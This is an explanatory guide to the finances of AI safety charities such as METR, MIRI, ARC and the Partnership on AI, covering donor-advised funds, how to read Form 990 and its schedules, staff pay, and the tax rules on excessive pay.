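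There isn't much evidence yet on how quickly AI donors will give their money away. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, told Pollard that people in AI "are giving now", but his company benefits when they open accounts. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects urgency about AI to speed up giving, even though he thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. Grants can also lag well behind a pledge. Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, and by late November 2026, a few weeks after the announcement, the first $500,000 had gone to local charities. The rest is meant to follow through 2027, which is quick for a donor-advised fund.

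Some delay is useful. A research group with eight staff could not sensibly spend $20 million in a year, and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". But AI safety grants are more urgent than grants to most causes, because a grant to test this year's models loses most of its value if it arrives in 2036.

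The Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, a 2021 bill in Congress that did not pass, would have let donors take the income tax deduction immediately only if their donor-advised fund paid the money out within 15 years. An employer could encourage faster payouts without a new law, for example by releasing its matching shares only as the employee's fund makes grants to working charities.

### Do they hide who is giving?

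A private foundation has to publish each grant. A charity that runs donor-advised funds lists the organisations it supports, but the public can't see which account a grant came from. If the charity gave MATS $500,000 in one year, the money might have come from one Anthropic employee or from a hundred unrelated donors.

Defenders reply, correctly, that the public wouldn't learn Priya's name if she gave to MATS directly either. But MATS would know who she was, whereas it might not if she gave through a fund and asked to stay anonymous.

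Donors can also keep large holdings out of view without using a donor-advised fund. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson. They have not disclosed which nonprofit. Outsiders therefore can't look up its tax return, which would help show how far the largest AI safety funder depends on Anthropic's share price.

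Donor anonymity causes the most trouble for groups that examine AI companies. METR bans gifts directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and the ban appears to cover grants those employees recommend from donor-advised funds. To apply it, METR would need to ask the charity that runs the fund who recommended a grant, and decline the money if the charity wouldn't say.

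## How do you read a Form 990?

METR reports gifts on the contributions line of its Form 990, whether donors give through a donor-advised fund, through a platform charity or by cheque. The main form is twelve pages long, and the filer's answers determine which extra schedules it must attach. A reader can learn most of what they need from about six of these pages, if they know what the numbers don't include.

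### Who files which form, and when

The version of Form 990 a nonprofit files depends on its size, unless it is a private foundation. Gross receipts are everything the nonprofit received during the year, before subtracting costs.

| Organisation | Form | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts normally $50,000 or less | 990-N | Name, address, tax number and one officer, but no accounts |
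| Gross receipts under $200,000 and total assets under $500,000 | 990-EZ | Short accounts |
| Gross receipts of $200,000 or more, or total assets of $500,000 or more | 990 | Full accounts, governance and pay |
| Private foundation of any size | 990-PF | Full accounts, each grant and the names of large donors |

A group that took in $150,000 but had $600,000 in the bank would have to file the full form. Small groups may file a longer version of the form than they are required to. Churches and some other religious bodies don't have to file, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation.

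The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the tax year ends, which is May 15 for a group that uses the calendar year. A group can get an automatic six-month extension, to November 15, as Tax990's *What IRS Form 990 do I file* explains. (One IRS page still describes an older three-month extension.)

Returns are therefore old by the time the public can read them. MIRI's finance chief signed its 2024 return on November 7, 2025, when the earliest spending in it was 22 months old, and the IRS still had to process the return before releasing it. Someone deciding where to give in December 2026 may find that the latest available return for many groups covers 2024.

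### Where to find a return

- **The IRS.** Its Tax Exempt Organization Search, linked from the IRS's *Charities and nonprofits* page, covers both an organisation's status and its filings. This is the best place to check that a group is still exempt.
- **ProPublica.** The news organisation's free Nonprofit Explorer puts each year's main figures on one page and links to the full return. It leaves out groups that file only a 990-N, and ProPublica warns that it may miss amended returns.
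- **State registers.** Most states rely on Form 990 to oversee charities, according to the IRS's *Form 990 resources and tools*. The return lists the states that require a copy, which for MIRI are California, Georgia and Massachusetts.
- **The organisation.** It must let anyone inspect its three most recent returns and must provide copies on request, though it may charge a reasonable fee or point to a website where it has posted them. If it refuses, both the organisation and the people responsible can face daily penalties.

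Asking the organisation is often the quickest way to get its newest return. Some groups offer much more than the law requires. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, for example, includes its exemption application, the IRS's approval letter, its bylaws and its conflict of interest policy.

Other websites compile data from returns, and their mistakes can be large. Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center* page gives the charity's 2023 expenses as $0 but lists salaries totaling more than $1 million. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* page cites a Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations, but describes the group as a public charity. These sites are useful for finding a grant or a name, but the return itself is a better source for figures.

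### METR's accounts for 2024

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Contributions | $13,603,035 |
| Investment income | $36,120 |
| **Total revenue** | **$13,639,155** |
| Expenses | $8,234,524 |
| **Revenue less expenses** | **$5,404,631** |
| Total assets | $6,544,206 |
| Liabilities | $1,139,575 |
| **Net assets** | **$5,404,631** |

Contributions made up 99.7% of revenue, so METR depended almost entirely on gifts and grants. It reported no income from fees.

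Net assets are what an organisation would have left after paying everything it owed, and readers often use them as a rough measure of its reserves. METR spent about $686,000 a month in 2024, and at that rate its net assets would last 7.9 months with no new income. A growing group uses up its reserves faster, so if METR's costs rose by half, the same money would last just over five months.

METR's surplus for 2024 exactly equals its net assets at the end of the year, so it began the year with no net assets. An established charity's net assets normally include savings from earlier years.

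METR began with nothing because it had previously been the evaluations team of another charity, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on aligning AI with human interests. ARC's 2023 return lists Elizabeth Barnes and other future METR staff among its employees. An old Every.org fundraiser, *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, raised $20,544 under ARC's tax number, so those donors legally gave to ARC.

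When the team left, ARC gave METR $4,553,935 and described the purpose as "program spin-off". Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* dates the grant to 2024. It equals a third of METR's revenue that year, its first, and most of the surplus that formed its reserve. Without the grant, METR would have finished the year $850,696 ahead, enough for about five weeks of spending.

The grant also reduced ARC's assets, which fell by half in 2024, to $3.7 million. That fall could alarm a reader who didn't know that ARC had handed over a whole programme. A charity that transfers more than a quarter of its net assets normally has to explain the transfer on Schedule N.

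The pay table on METR's return also shows that a related organisation paid part of six staff members' salaries in 2024. If they were working for METR at the time, a full year of its work cost more than $8.2 million, which makes its reserve slightly smaller relative to its costs.

### Reading the main parts of the form

**Programme description (Part III).** The charity describes its three largest programmes and gives the cost of each. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes two, research and outreach, which together cost $5,007,867. It names three papers from 2024, on the limits of AI evaluations, verifying international agreements and the assumptions behind AI tests. It also mentions interviews on shows such as PBS News Hour. A reader can look up all of these. A description that could fit any year, with no papers, courses or events to check, is a reason to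 ask questions.

Mission statements are less reliable because charities tend to copy them from one return to the next. MIRI's still includes the aim to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary, but its 2024 programmes focused on AI policy and on warning people about the dangers of superintelligent AI, and none involved building one. Charities also report in Part III whether they have significantly changed their programmes, and explain any such changes on Schedule O.

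**Governance (Part VI).** The most serious question is whether the charity discovered a significant diversion of its assets, such as theft, during the year. Other questions cover family and business ties among its leaders, whether the board keeps minutes, and whether every director received the return before the charity filed it. The charity also reports how many of its voting directors are independent; at MIRI, three of the five were.

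The charity also states whether it has policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and keeping documents. Federal tax law doesn't require these policies, but a new group can download all three in an afternoon, so a "no" from a charity that spends $8 million a year is more informative than a "yes".

Searching for directors' names can also reveal ties to other organizations. Adam Gleave, an unpaid director of METR, runs FAR.AI, another AI safety research charity. Such overlap is common in a small field, and an expert director can help a charity a lot. But the two groups may seek grants from the same funders, so a donor could reasonably ask how METR's board handles decisions that affect both.

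**Functional expenses (Part IX).** Each row is a type of cost, such as salaries, travel or rent. The charity divides each cost between its programmes, management and fundraising. Pay and benefits made up three quarters of MIRI's spending in 2024, as one would expect of a research group. A large figure for outside contractors deserves a closer look. If the line for miscellaneous fees exceeds 10% of total expenses, the charity must itemise those fees on Schedule O.

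**Balance sheet (Part X).** Not all net assets are money the charity can spend. Some may be grants that funders have promised but not yet paid, which the form lists separately from cash. Others may carry donors' restrictions, and the form shows their total near the bottom of the page.

MIRI had $15.2 million in net assets at the end of 2024, enough for 28 months at that year's rate of spending. But about $5.6 million of that came from a gift that it had agreed not to spend before 2025. Without that money, its reserves would have lasted about 18 months.

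### Schedules B, O and R

Schedules A and C cover public support and lobbying. Schedules B, O and R deal with donors, explanations and connected organisations.

**Schedule B** lists large donors, but a public charity can withhold their names, so readers have to look for them elsewhere. METR, for example, names many of its supporters on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but doesn't say how much each gave.

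Grantmakers' own returns reveal only some of a nonprofit's funding sources. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* page lists three funders for 2024: ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. ARC's grant is by far the largest, and the three grants total less than $5 million. A reader can't trace the remaining contributions to METR, more than $8.6 million, in this way. Even the traced money may have an unknown source, because community foundations commonly run donor-advised funds.

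**Schedule O**, near the end of the return, is for written explanations, and every organisation that files the full form must complete it. Charities use it to explain awkward answers from Part VI, describe how they enforce their conflict of interest policy, and state whether they give the public their financial statements. It is the first place to look when an answer elsewhere in the return is puzzling.

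**Schedule R** lists related organisations, so it can show that what looks like one group is several. For example, MATS is the only member of a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd, so that company should appear on MATS's Schedule R for any year it existed. METR's Schedule R should list the organisation that paid part of its staff's salaries, most likely ARC.

The schedule also covers payments from a charity to a related organisation that is tax-exempt but not charitable, such as a 501(c)(4), so readers can use it to check whether a research charity is funding its own lobbying arm. The check fails if the filer reports no related organisations, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did.

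### Why one year can look rich and the next poor

MIRI is the clearest example in AI safety of a charity that recorded a large gift in one year and spent it over several.

In 2021, a cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI digital tokens, which it sold for $15,592,829. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the donor let it spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. The full amount still counted as 2021 revenue because MIRI had already received the money.

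The table compares the results in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* with what they would have been if MIRI had counted the gift only as it became available to spend. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Result on the return | Result with the gift spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | +18.8 | +5.7 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
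| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | −5.0 | −2.5 |

A single year's Form 990 can mislead. From 2021 through 2024, MIRI took in $30.9 million and spent $25.5 million, but in 2024 alone it spent more than four times its income. Someone who saw only the 2021 return might have concluded that MIRI would not need donations for years.

Even with the gift spread out, MIRI lost $5.9 million from 2022 to 2024 because it raised much less than it spent. The rest of its 2021 surplus covered nearly all of the gap, but MIRI couldn't have kept running such losses indefinitely.

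The loss reported on a Form 990 can also differ from the fall in a charity's net assets, because the form's revenue figure excludes gains on investments the charity still holds. In 2024, MIRI reported a loss of almost $5 million, but its net assets fell by $4.4 million because the investments it still held gained $558,101.

By the time the 2024 return was available, MIRI's situation had changed again. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, raising $1.8 million from about 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In early 2026, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its reserves had roughly tripled. The two large gifts should appear on a return that isn't due until May 2027, or November with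 an extension. Until then, a donor who relied on tax returns could easily think that MIRI was running out of money.

Gifts made around New Year can also be recorded in a different year from when they reach the bank. In January 2026, MIRI counted just over $1.6 million from its fundraiser's donors. The total rose to $1.8 million after MIRI added cheques posted by December 31, along with employer matches and donor-advised fund grants that arrived in early 2026 but counted towards December under its accounting rules.

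The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and other groups to work on responsible AI, had a similar pattern over a longer period. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* page shows surpluses totalling $13.9 million in 2017 and 2018, followed by losses in each of the next five years. The losses totalled $7.3 million, about half of the early surplus, and the group returned to a small surplus in 2024. The figures don't show whether its first funders intended their money to last that long, but the five losses in a row were not a sign of imminent collapse.

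However, a large grant doesn't always appear in full on the return for the year it was announced. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million that October, more than METR's total revenue for 2024. Once ARC's grant is subtracted, at most $9 million of that year's contributions could have come from this award. Charities generally wait to record a promised grant if it depends on unmet conditions, such as reaching a research milestone, so the rest of METR's award may appear on later returns.

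FAR.AI had $24.3 million in revenue and $8.6 million in expenses in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Before deciding that FAR.AI has more money than it needs, a donor should ask how many years of work that revenue has to cover.

### What an audit adds

The charity prepares its own Form 990, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. The IRS releases returns without first verifying the figures. In an audit, an independent accountant tests the charity's records against evidence such as bank statements and contracts, then gives an opinion on whether its financial statements present its finances fairly.

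The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), the charity behind Wikipedia, says its Form 990 repeats much of the financial data from its audit report, which it publishes earlier in the year. An audit report also has notes that can answer questions the Form 990 leaves open, such as what purposes donors have restricted their money to and when promised grants will arrive. The report must also disclose any substantial doubt the auditor has that the charity can survive another year.

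Part XII of Form 990 shows whether an accountant compiled, reviewed or audited the charity's financial statements. An accountant who compiles statements only puts the charity's own figures in the right format. A review adds some questions and basic checks, but only an audit tests the underlying records.

Auditors also report serious problems with a charity's financial controls. ProPublica notes that the 2024 audit of one research charity outside AI safety, with revenue of $14.4 million, found a "material weakness in internal controls", meaning the charity's systems could miss a major error in its accounts. The finding isn't evidence that anyone took money, but a donor should ask what the charity has done to fix the weakness.

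ProPublica links to audits only for nonprofits that spent at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year. AI safety groups funded mainly by private donations usually don't meet that threshold, so a donor will have to ask the group for its audit report. Some states, including California, require larger charities to have an audit. A very small group may reasonably decide to spend its money on research instead of an audit.

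### Why the overhead ratio misleads

Many donors look for the share of a charity's spending that goes to its programmes. The rest, spent on management and fundraising, is its overhead. The rating site GiveRadar reports that METR spent 84% on programmes in 2024. MIRI's return gives 77%, but the difference does not show that METR used its money better.

Each charity decides how to divide its costs. It needs a reasonable basis for the split, but two honest accountants could reach different answers. For example, an employee who costs METR $250,000 a year might both design experiments and manage the team. If METR counted all of that cost as research instead of management, its programme share would rise by three percentage points, even though the work was the same.

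Low overhead can also be a bad sign. MIRI spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024, or 0.3% of its expenses, but it received less than $600,000 in contributions that year and had not run a fundraiser since 2019. When it next ran one, it raised many times what it had spent on fundraising in 2024. Spending too little on management can do more damage, as it did at the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, where bookkeeping failed to keep up with growth.

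The ratio is still useful at the extremes, though a seven-point difference between two research groups gives a donor almost no information. If a charity spends most of its money on fundraising year after year, donors should find out why. Comparing a charity with its own earlier returns can also help, because a sudden change may reflect a move, a lawsuit or a new way of allocating salaries.

GiveRadar also gives METR an "Integrity Assessment" of 63 out of 100, against an average of 89 for similar charities. METR was new, and ProPublica lists only its 2024 return, so any score based on its filings uses little historical data. A donor would learn more by reading the return and asking METR about anything that looks odd.

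Form 990's revenue total, like the public support calculation, leaves out donated services, which can matter to an AI evaluator's independence. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges using significant free access to their models. MATS lists ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI in 2026, which it values at $120,000. Both groups disclose this support on their websites, where a donor is more likely to find it than in Form 990's revenue figures.

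Form 990 doesn't measure the quality of research. If METR spent $1 million on a test of whether AI models can escape human control, it would report the cost as programme spending even if the test was badly designed. To judge the quality, a donor has to read METR's published work or ask a researcher who doesn't depend on METR for money.

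## What do the filings say about pay, and when is pay too high?

Salaries are the largest cost at most research groups, and Form 990 is the main place where an outsider can see who earns what. Part VII lists the names and pay of a charity's leaders and best-paid staff. Readers often misread these figures because one person's pay can be split across three columns, two employers or two years.

### Whose pay is public?

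MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), like every full return, has the rules printed above its pay table.

| Who | When the charity must list them |
|---|---|
| Current officers and directors | Always, even if they earn nothing |
| Key employees | Always |
| The five best-paid other employees | If they earn more than $100,000 |
| Former officers, key employees and best-paid staff | If they earn more than $100,000 |
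| Former directors | If they earn more than $10,000 for having been directors |
| The five best-paid contractors | If they earn more than $100,000 |

A key employee is roughly someone who earns more than $150,000 and either helps run the whole organisation or controls at least a tenth of it. Pay from related organisations counts towards the $100,000 threshold for employees.

The filings don't name most other staff. MIRI had 28 employees in 2024 and paid 15 people more than $100,000, but its table lists only 11 of them. Small contractors are even harder to identify. ARC's 2024 return, which Siviq reproduces, reports 82 people outside the United States who did technical contract work, but doesn't name them. They received a total of $356,622, or about $4,300 each on average.

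A fiscal sponsor's return has the same limits. If Maya earns $93,000 from her sponsor, she won't appear in its pay table, even though she leads the project.

A nonprofit's filing can also leave out pay from a sister organisation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported no related organisations, so any salary its unpaid president, Dan Hendrycks, gets from the Center for AI Safety would appear only on the Center's return.

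### The three pay columns

The first pay column covers pay from the charity itself, including salary, bonuses and taxable benefits, as reported to the IRS on tax forms such as the W-2. The second covers the same kinds of pay from related organisations. The third is an estimate of other compensation, such as retirement contributions, health insurance and pay the charity has promised for later.

ProPublica shows all three columns for METR. These are the five people with the highest totals in 2024:

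| Person | Rank by first column | Paid by METR | Paid by related organisations | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao Lin | 6th | $184,335 | $84,127 | $5,993 | $274,455 |
| Chris Painter | 8th | $167,556 | $84,123 | $7,358 | $259,037 |
| Elizabeth Barnes | 7th | $172,737 | $75,637 | $6,416 | $254,790 |
| Emma Abele | 5th | $190,395 | $52,375 | $6,849 | $249,619 |
| Maksym Taran | 1st | $243,560 | $0 | $0 | $243,560 |

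The most common mistake is to read only the first column. Someone who did that would think METR's founder earned $172,737, which is $82,000 too low, and that Taran was the best-paid person on the list, when he was fifth.

The mistake also distorts comparisons over time. According to Lucido Data, ARC paid Barnes $224,576 in 2023, before METR became independent. Her pay rose by about 11% in 2024 when the related organisation's payment is included, but METR's first column alone makes it look like a 23% cut.

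METR's table doesn't name the related organisation, which Schedule R should list. For Kyle Scott, who was an officer of both charities, it was ARC. ARC's return lists him with $94,127 from ARC and $141,577 from a related organisation, and METR's return has the same two figures the other way round.

The evidence for the other five people is good but indirect. ARC finished spinning off its evaluations team in May 2024. Barnes, Lin, Painter and a fourth colleague each got 30% to 33% of their year's pay from the related organisation, about the share they would have earned by late April.

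Scott's pay is also easy to count twice. He earned $235,704 from the two charities combined, and both returns report the full amount, so adding them together gives $471,408. Siviq's ARC page undercounts his pay because it labels the METR portion "other" and leaves it out of his total.

The third column can matter just as much. At MIRI, researcher Abram Demski ranked ninth by the first column in 2024, with $169,915, but third once his $132,111 in other compensation is added. Scott Garrabrant had $296,735 in the first column and $222,834 in the third. Health insurance rarely costs that much, so MIRI may have promised to pay them more later, but its return doesn't explain either amount.

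MIRI's finance chief, Jimmy Rintjema, was paid even though he has a zero in the first column. The third column lists $117,221 for him, and another schedule shows that MIRI paid exactly that amount to a contractor in Canada or Mexico for bookkeeping, budgeting and other administrative work.

### Comparing one year with another

The pay table always covers a calendar year, even if the charity's accounts don't. A group whose financial year ended on June 30, 2025 would report pay for calendar 2024 beside spending for July 2024 to June 2025. If it gave everyone a raise in January 2025, the raise would be included in its expenses but not in its pay table.

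People who join or leave during the year cause bigger distortions. ProPublica shows that the Partnership on AI paid Calvin Phoon, its operations chief, $21,534 in 2023 and $191,818 in 2024. He most likely joined late in 2023. Terah Lyons stopped being the Partnership's executive director in January 2021 but received $153,192 that year, more than seven months of her 2020 pay. The payment may have included severance.

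ProPublica's "Executive Compensation" line is also a poor guide to trends in pay. MIRI's figure rose from $1.3 million in 2023 to $3.1 million in 2024, while its other salaries fell from $2.8 million to $1.2 million. The total rose only about 4%, so MIRI seems to have moved several researchers' pay from other salaries to executive compensation. The Partnership on AI's executive figure rose fivefold in the same year, while its other salaries fell.

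### What Schedules J and L add

A charity must complete **Schedule J** for anyone in the pay table whose total exceeds $150,000, and for any former officer or employee it lists. The schedule divides the table's first two columns into base salary, bonuses and other payments, and the third into retirement or deferred pay and untaxed benefits. This lets a reader tell a $300,000 salary from a $200,000 salary with a $100,000 bonus.

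The last column of Schedule J helps prevent another kind of double counting. If a charity promises its director $50,000 in 2024 and pays it in 2026, the money can appear on both years' returns. The last column shows how much of this year's pay the charity reported as deferred on earlier returns.

The charity also states on Schedule J whether it gave anyone perks such as first-class travel, a housing allowance or club membership. It reports severance payments and any pay that depended on its revenue. If a director gets 5% of every donation, for example, a donor should ask whether the board has capped the amount.

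Schedule J can contain mistakes. MIRI's main table lists $10,635 in other compensation for its president, Nate Soares, but its Schedule J lists $30,635. One of these figures is probably a typing error.

**Schedule L** covers other benefits, such as loans, grants and business deals, that go to insiders, their relatives or companies they partly own. Suppose the four researchers' institute pays its director $200,000 and hires the director's husband as a consultant for $120,000. The pay table would show only the director's salary, and the consulting contract would go on Schedule L. The charity must also report on this schedule any payment to an insider that it knows was excessive.

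Charities with nothing to report on Schedule L leave it out, so its absence is normally a good sign. The questions that determine whether a charity must file it are in Part IV of the main form, and ARC answered "no" to all of them for 2024.

### What four AI safety charities pay

The table gives total pay from all three columns for 2024.

| Charity | Spending | Leader | Best-paid research or technical employee |
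|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million | Elizabeth Barnes, $254,790, and Emma Abele, $249,619 | Tao Lin, $274,455 |
| ARC | $4.5 million, not counting its grant to METR | Jacob Hilton, $341,265 | Eric Neyman, $246,023 |
| MIRI | $6.5 million | Malo Bourgon, $260,535 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, $611,988 |
| Partnership on AI | $8.4 million | Rebecca Finlay, $368,023 | Tina Park, $214,347 |

METR has two leaders in the table because both had "CEO" in their titles that year.

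Apart from Yudkowsky, everyone in the table earned between about $214,000 and $368,000. Budget size explains little of the difference, since ARC spent the least but paid its leader more than METR or MIRI did. Some people outside the table earned much less. Lucido Data's *The EleutherAI Institute* gives $165,000 for the lead researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI models work, and between $104,000 and $111,000 for two others. The Partnership on AI's head of AI safety earned $170,973.

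Yudkowsky, who chairs MIRI's board and is its head researcher, is the clear exception. His pay from the first column was $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024. His 2024 total was 9% of MIRI's spending and slightly more than the contributions MIRI received that year, when it funded its work mainly from earlier gifts. In 2021, MIRI paid another employee, Edward Kmett, almost the same amount, $599,902, which was more than four times what its president earned.

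Pay at AI companies is harder to document because companies don't file Form 990. Some of the best evidence comes from OpenAI's early years, when it was purely a nonprofit. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI paid a top researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016. It paid another, Ian Goodfellow, more than $800,000 for part of the year. Pay and benefits made up over $7 million of the $11 million it spent.

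Job advertisements give more recent evidence on base salaries, because California requires all but the smallest employers to include a pay range. These ranges leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary. For instance, 10,000 Anthropic shares would have been worth $830,000 at the listing price. A charity has no shares to offer, so even if it matched a company's salary, it would usually pay much less overall.

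### Is high pay a good use of donations?

The case for high pay is that AI safety charities recruit from the same small pool as AI companies. If a charity's best evaluator leaves for a company that pays three times as much, the charity loses that person's experience and may need months to find a replacement. A charity that evaluates AI models is also more useful to the public if its staff understand the newest ones, even if it costs more to run.

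Higher salaries mean that donations fund fewer researchers. With $2 million for salaries, a charity could hire ten researchers at $200,000 or five at $400,000. Hiring five makes sense only if they would do better work than the ten, or if the charity couldn't find ten good people at the lower salary. Many people accept less money to work on a problem they consider urgent, so a charity that matched company salaries would probably overpay some of them.

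High pay might also affect what people are willing to say. Someone who earns $600,000 for warning about AI would have a financial reason not to change their mind. This concern is weaker when the person could earn at least as much at an AI company, since they would have less to lose by leaving, and stronger when no other employer would pay them nearly as much.

The right salary depends on what the charity would lose if the person left, so a donor can't tell from the pay table whether someone is paid too much. High pay for a researcher with offers from AI companies is easier to defend than the same pay for a founder who helped choose the board.

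### When does pay break the law?

A charity may pay high salaries, but they must be reasonable for the work. Excessive pay for an insider counts as private inurement.

The IRS guide on inurement says examiners should look at a person's total compensation, including benefits, and consider their qualifications, duties and hours. One useful test is whether the charity would have to pay an outsider as much for the same work. In a 1969 ruling, the IRS accepted a hospital's payments to a radiologist who had negotiated at arm's length and didn't control the hospital. The payments were also comparable to what radiologists earned for similar work at similar hospitals.

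A law school lost its tax exemption after its officers tried to pass off benefits as reasonable pay. The benefits included interest-free loans, scholarships for their children and non-business travel.

A charity can compare its salaries with those at companies as well as other charities, but the jobs must be similar. This helps an AI safety group justify a high salary for a researcher who could do much the same work at OpenAI. It helps less in justifying a high salary for the director of a ten-person institute, whose job can't reasonably be compared with running a trillion-dollar company. It is less clear how much weight a board can give to the shares companies offer as part of pay, because their value could double or collapse.

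### Three steps that protect a salary

A charity can make an insider's salary much harder for the IRS to challenge by following three steps, which EY's *Congressional Research Service issues analysis of private inurement* (2026) summarises:

1. Board members with no conflict of interest review and approve the pay.
2. They base the decision on suitable data about what comparable jobs pay.
3. They record the decision and their reasons at the time.

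The board must approve the pay before the charity commits to it. The IRS must then presume the salary is reasonable unless it finds evidence to the contrary. A charity with annual receipts below $1 million needs pay data from only three comparable organisations.

Part VI of Form 990 shows whether a charity took these steps. MIRI reports on Schedule O that its board received industry salary comparisons, and that members with a conflict withdrew from the discussion and the vote. If that is what happened, the presumption should protect Yudkowsky's pay. The return doesn't include the comparisons, so a donor who doubts the figure could ask MIRI which jobs the board looked at.

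ARC answered "no" for its top official and "yes" for other staff. But its explanation is reassuring. The independent board members approved the salary bands recommended for all staff in an independent survey, and Hilton's pay did not rise when he became executive director.

### What happens if a charity overpays an insider?

Until 1996, the IRS's main remedy for overpayment was to revoke the charity's tax exemption, which could hurt the people the charity served more than the person it overpaid. That year Congress added section 4958 to the tax code, which taxes the person who benefited. The IRS can impose this tax instead of revoking the exemption, or do both.

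The tax applies to people with substantial influence over a public charity or 501(c)(4) organisation, and to their families. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs always count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). A well-paid researcher with no say in running the charity normally doesn't count. A person's first contract is exempt if it fixes the pay and the person wasn't already an insider.

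Suppose the institute's board pays its director $400,000 for a job worth at most $300,000, an excess of $100,000. The board has no salary data and keeps no record of its reasons.

- **The director** owes a 25% tax, or $25,000, and must return the $100,000 to the institute with interest.
- **If the director doesn't correct the overpayment in time**, a further 200% tax adds $200,000, making $225,000 in tax.
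- **Board members who approved the salary knowing it was excessive** owe 10%, or $10,000 between them. The most they can owe for one transaction is $20,000, a limit they would reach if the excess were $200,000.

The institute itself owes no tax under section 4958. Its board members can avoid the tax if they had reasonable cause and did not act wilfully, and written advice from a lawyer or accountant can help show that they didn't know the pay was excessive. The IRS can cancel the director's 25% tax if there was reasonable cause and the director repaid the money promptly.

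If the board had followed the three steps and found similar jobs that paid $400,000, the IRS would have to show that the comparisons were poor or that the salary was unreasonable for some other reason. The steps might take the board an hour, and they could save the director a great deal of money.

### Pay above $1 million

Section 4960 imposes a separate 21% tax on pay above $1 million a year and on some large severance payments. The charity, not the employee, owes this tax, even if the pay is reasonable. Pay from related organisations counts towards the $1 million.

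The tax used to cover only a charity's five highest-paid employees and people who had been in that group in earlier years. Congress widened it in 2025 to cover any employee, starting with tax years that begin in 2026. A charity that paid eight researchers $1.4 million each would now owe $84,000 for each of them, or $672,000 in total. Under the old rule, it might have owed tax on only five of them, or $420,000.

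Nobody in the pay tables of METR, ARC, MIRI or the Partnership on AI came close to $1 million in 2024. But a charity that tried to match pay at the top AI companies could reach that threshold quickly. A charity that paid a researcher $1.9 million today, as OpenAI did in 2016, would owe about $189,000 in tax on top of the salary.

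## How do you check a group that files no return of its own?

Many AI safety groups have no Form 990 for a donor to read. Some are projects of a fiscal sponsor, some are very new or very small, and others are foreign charities or companies.

A donor should first ask the group for the exact legal name and tax number of the organisation that will receive the money. A genuine group can answer in one email. If a group won't answer, the donor can't tell who would own the gift or whether it is deductible, and should give elsewhere.

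### Sponsored projects

Suppose a donor is considering $50,000 for Maya's project and knows her sponsor's name and EIN.

1. Look up the EIN in the IRS's Tax Exempt Organization Search and confirm that the sponsor is still exempt.
2. Ask the sponsor whether it houses the project. Some sponsors answer this in public: Convergence Analysis names past and present projects in its own advertisement.
3. Look for the project in the programme descriptions on the sponsor's return. Sponsors don't have to list their projects, so a missing name is not a bad sign.
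4. Ask Maya for her budget and the latest balance statement from her sponsor.
5. Ask the sponsor for its audited accounts, and check that it has enough money to cover its restricted funds.

The sponsor must show its return to anyone who asks, but neither it nor Maya has to show an outsider the project's accounts. They may turn down a $100 donor's request just because they are busy. A $50,000 donor can reasonably make the balance statement a condition of the gift, and has reason to worry if the sponsor can't produce one.

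### New and very small charities

A charity that formed in January 2026 and uses the calendar year doesn't have to file its first return until May 2027, or November with an extension. Until then, the main documents are its articles of incorporation, its application for exemption and the IRS's approval letter. Once the IRS has approved the application, the law requires the charity to show both the application and the letter to anyone who asks. It doesn't have to share a pending application, though it has little reason to withhold one from a serious donor.

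A donor should also ask for the first year's budget, the names of the directors and the current bank balance. If the group used to be a sponsored project, its former sponsor's return may show what the group spent before it left.

Groups that normally take in $50,000 or less a year can file the 990-N, which contains no financial statements but does list any other names the group uses and whether it is closing down. The filing can also help you spot exaggeration, because a group with that income is unlikely to be paying three full-time researchers, if that is what it claims.

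The smallest groups may not appear in the IRS search. According to the IRS, donors can deduct gifts to an organisation with less than $5,000 in annual gross receipts even if it has never applied for exemption. The group must still be charitable, and the donor may have to prove that it is.

The best evidence of any small group's finances is a one-page list of income and spending with a matching bank statement. The law doesn't require the group to give donors either document, but a treasurer who handles $20,000 a year could put them together in an evening, so a flat refusal would be a good reason not to give.

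### Companies

A private US company doesn't normally publish accounts. State records confirm that it exists but usually contain little about its finances. A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its mission at least every two years, but it isn't legally required to publish the report. Companies listed on a stock exchange, by contrast, file detailed accounts with the securities regulator.

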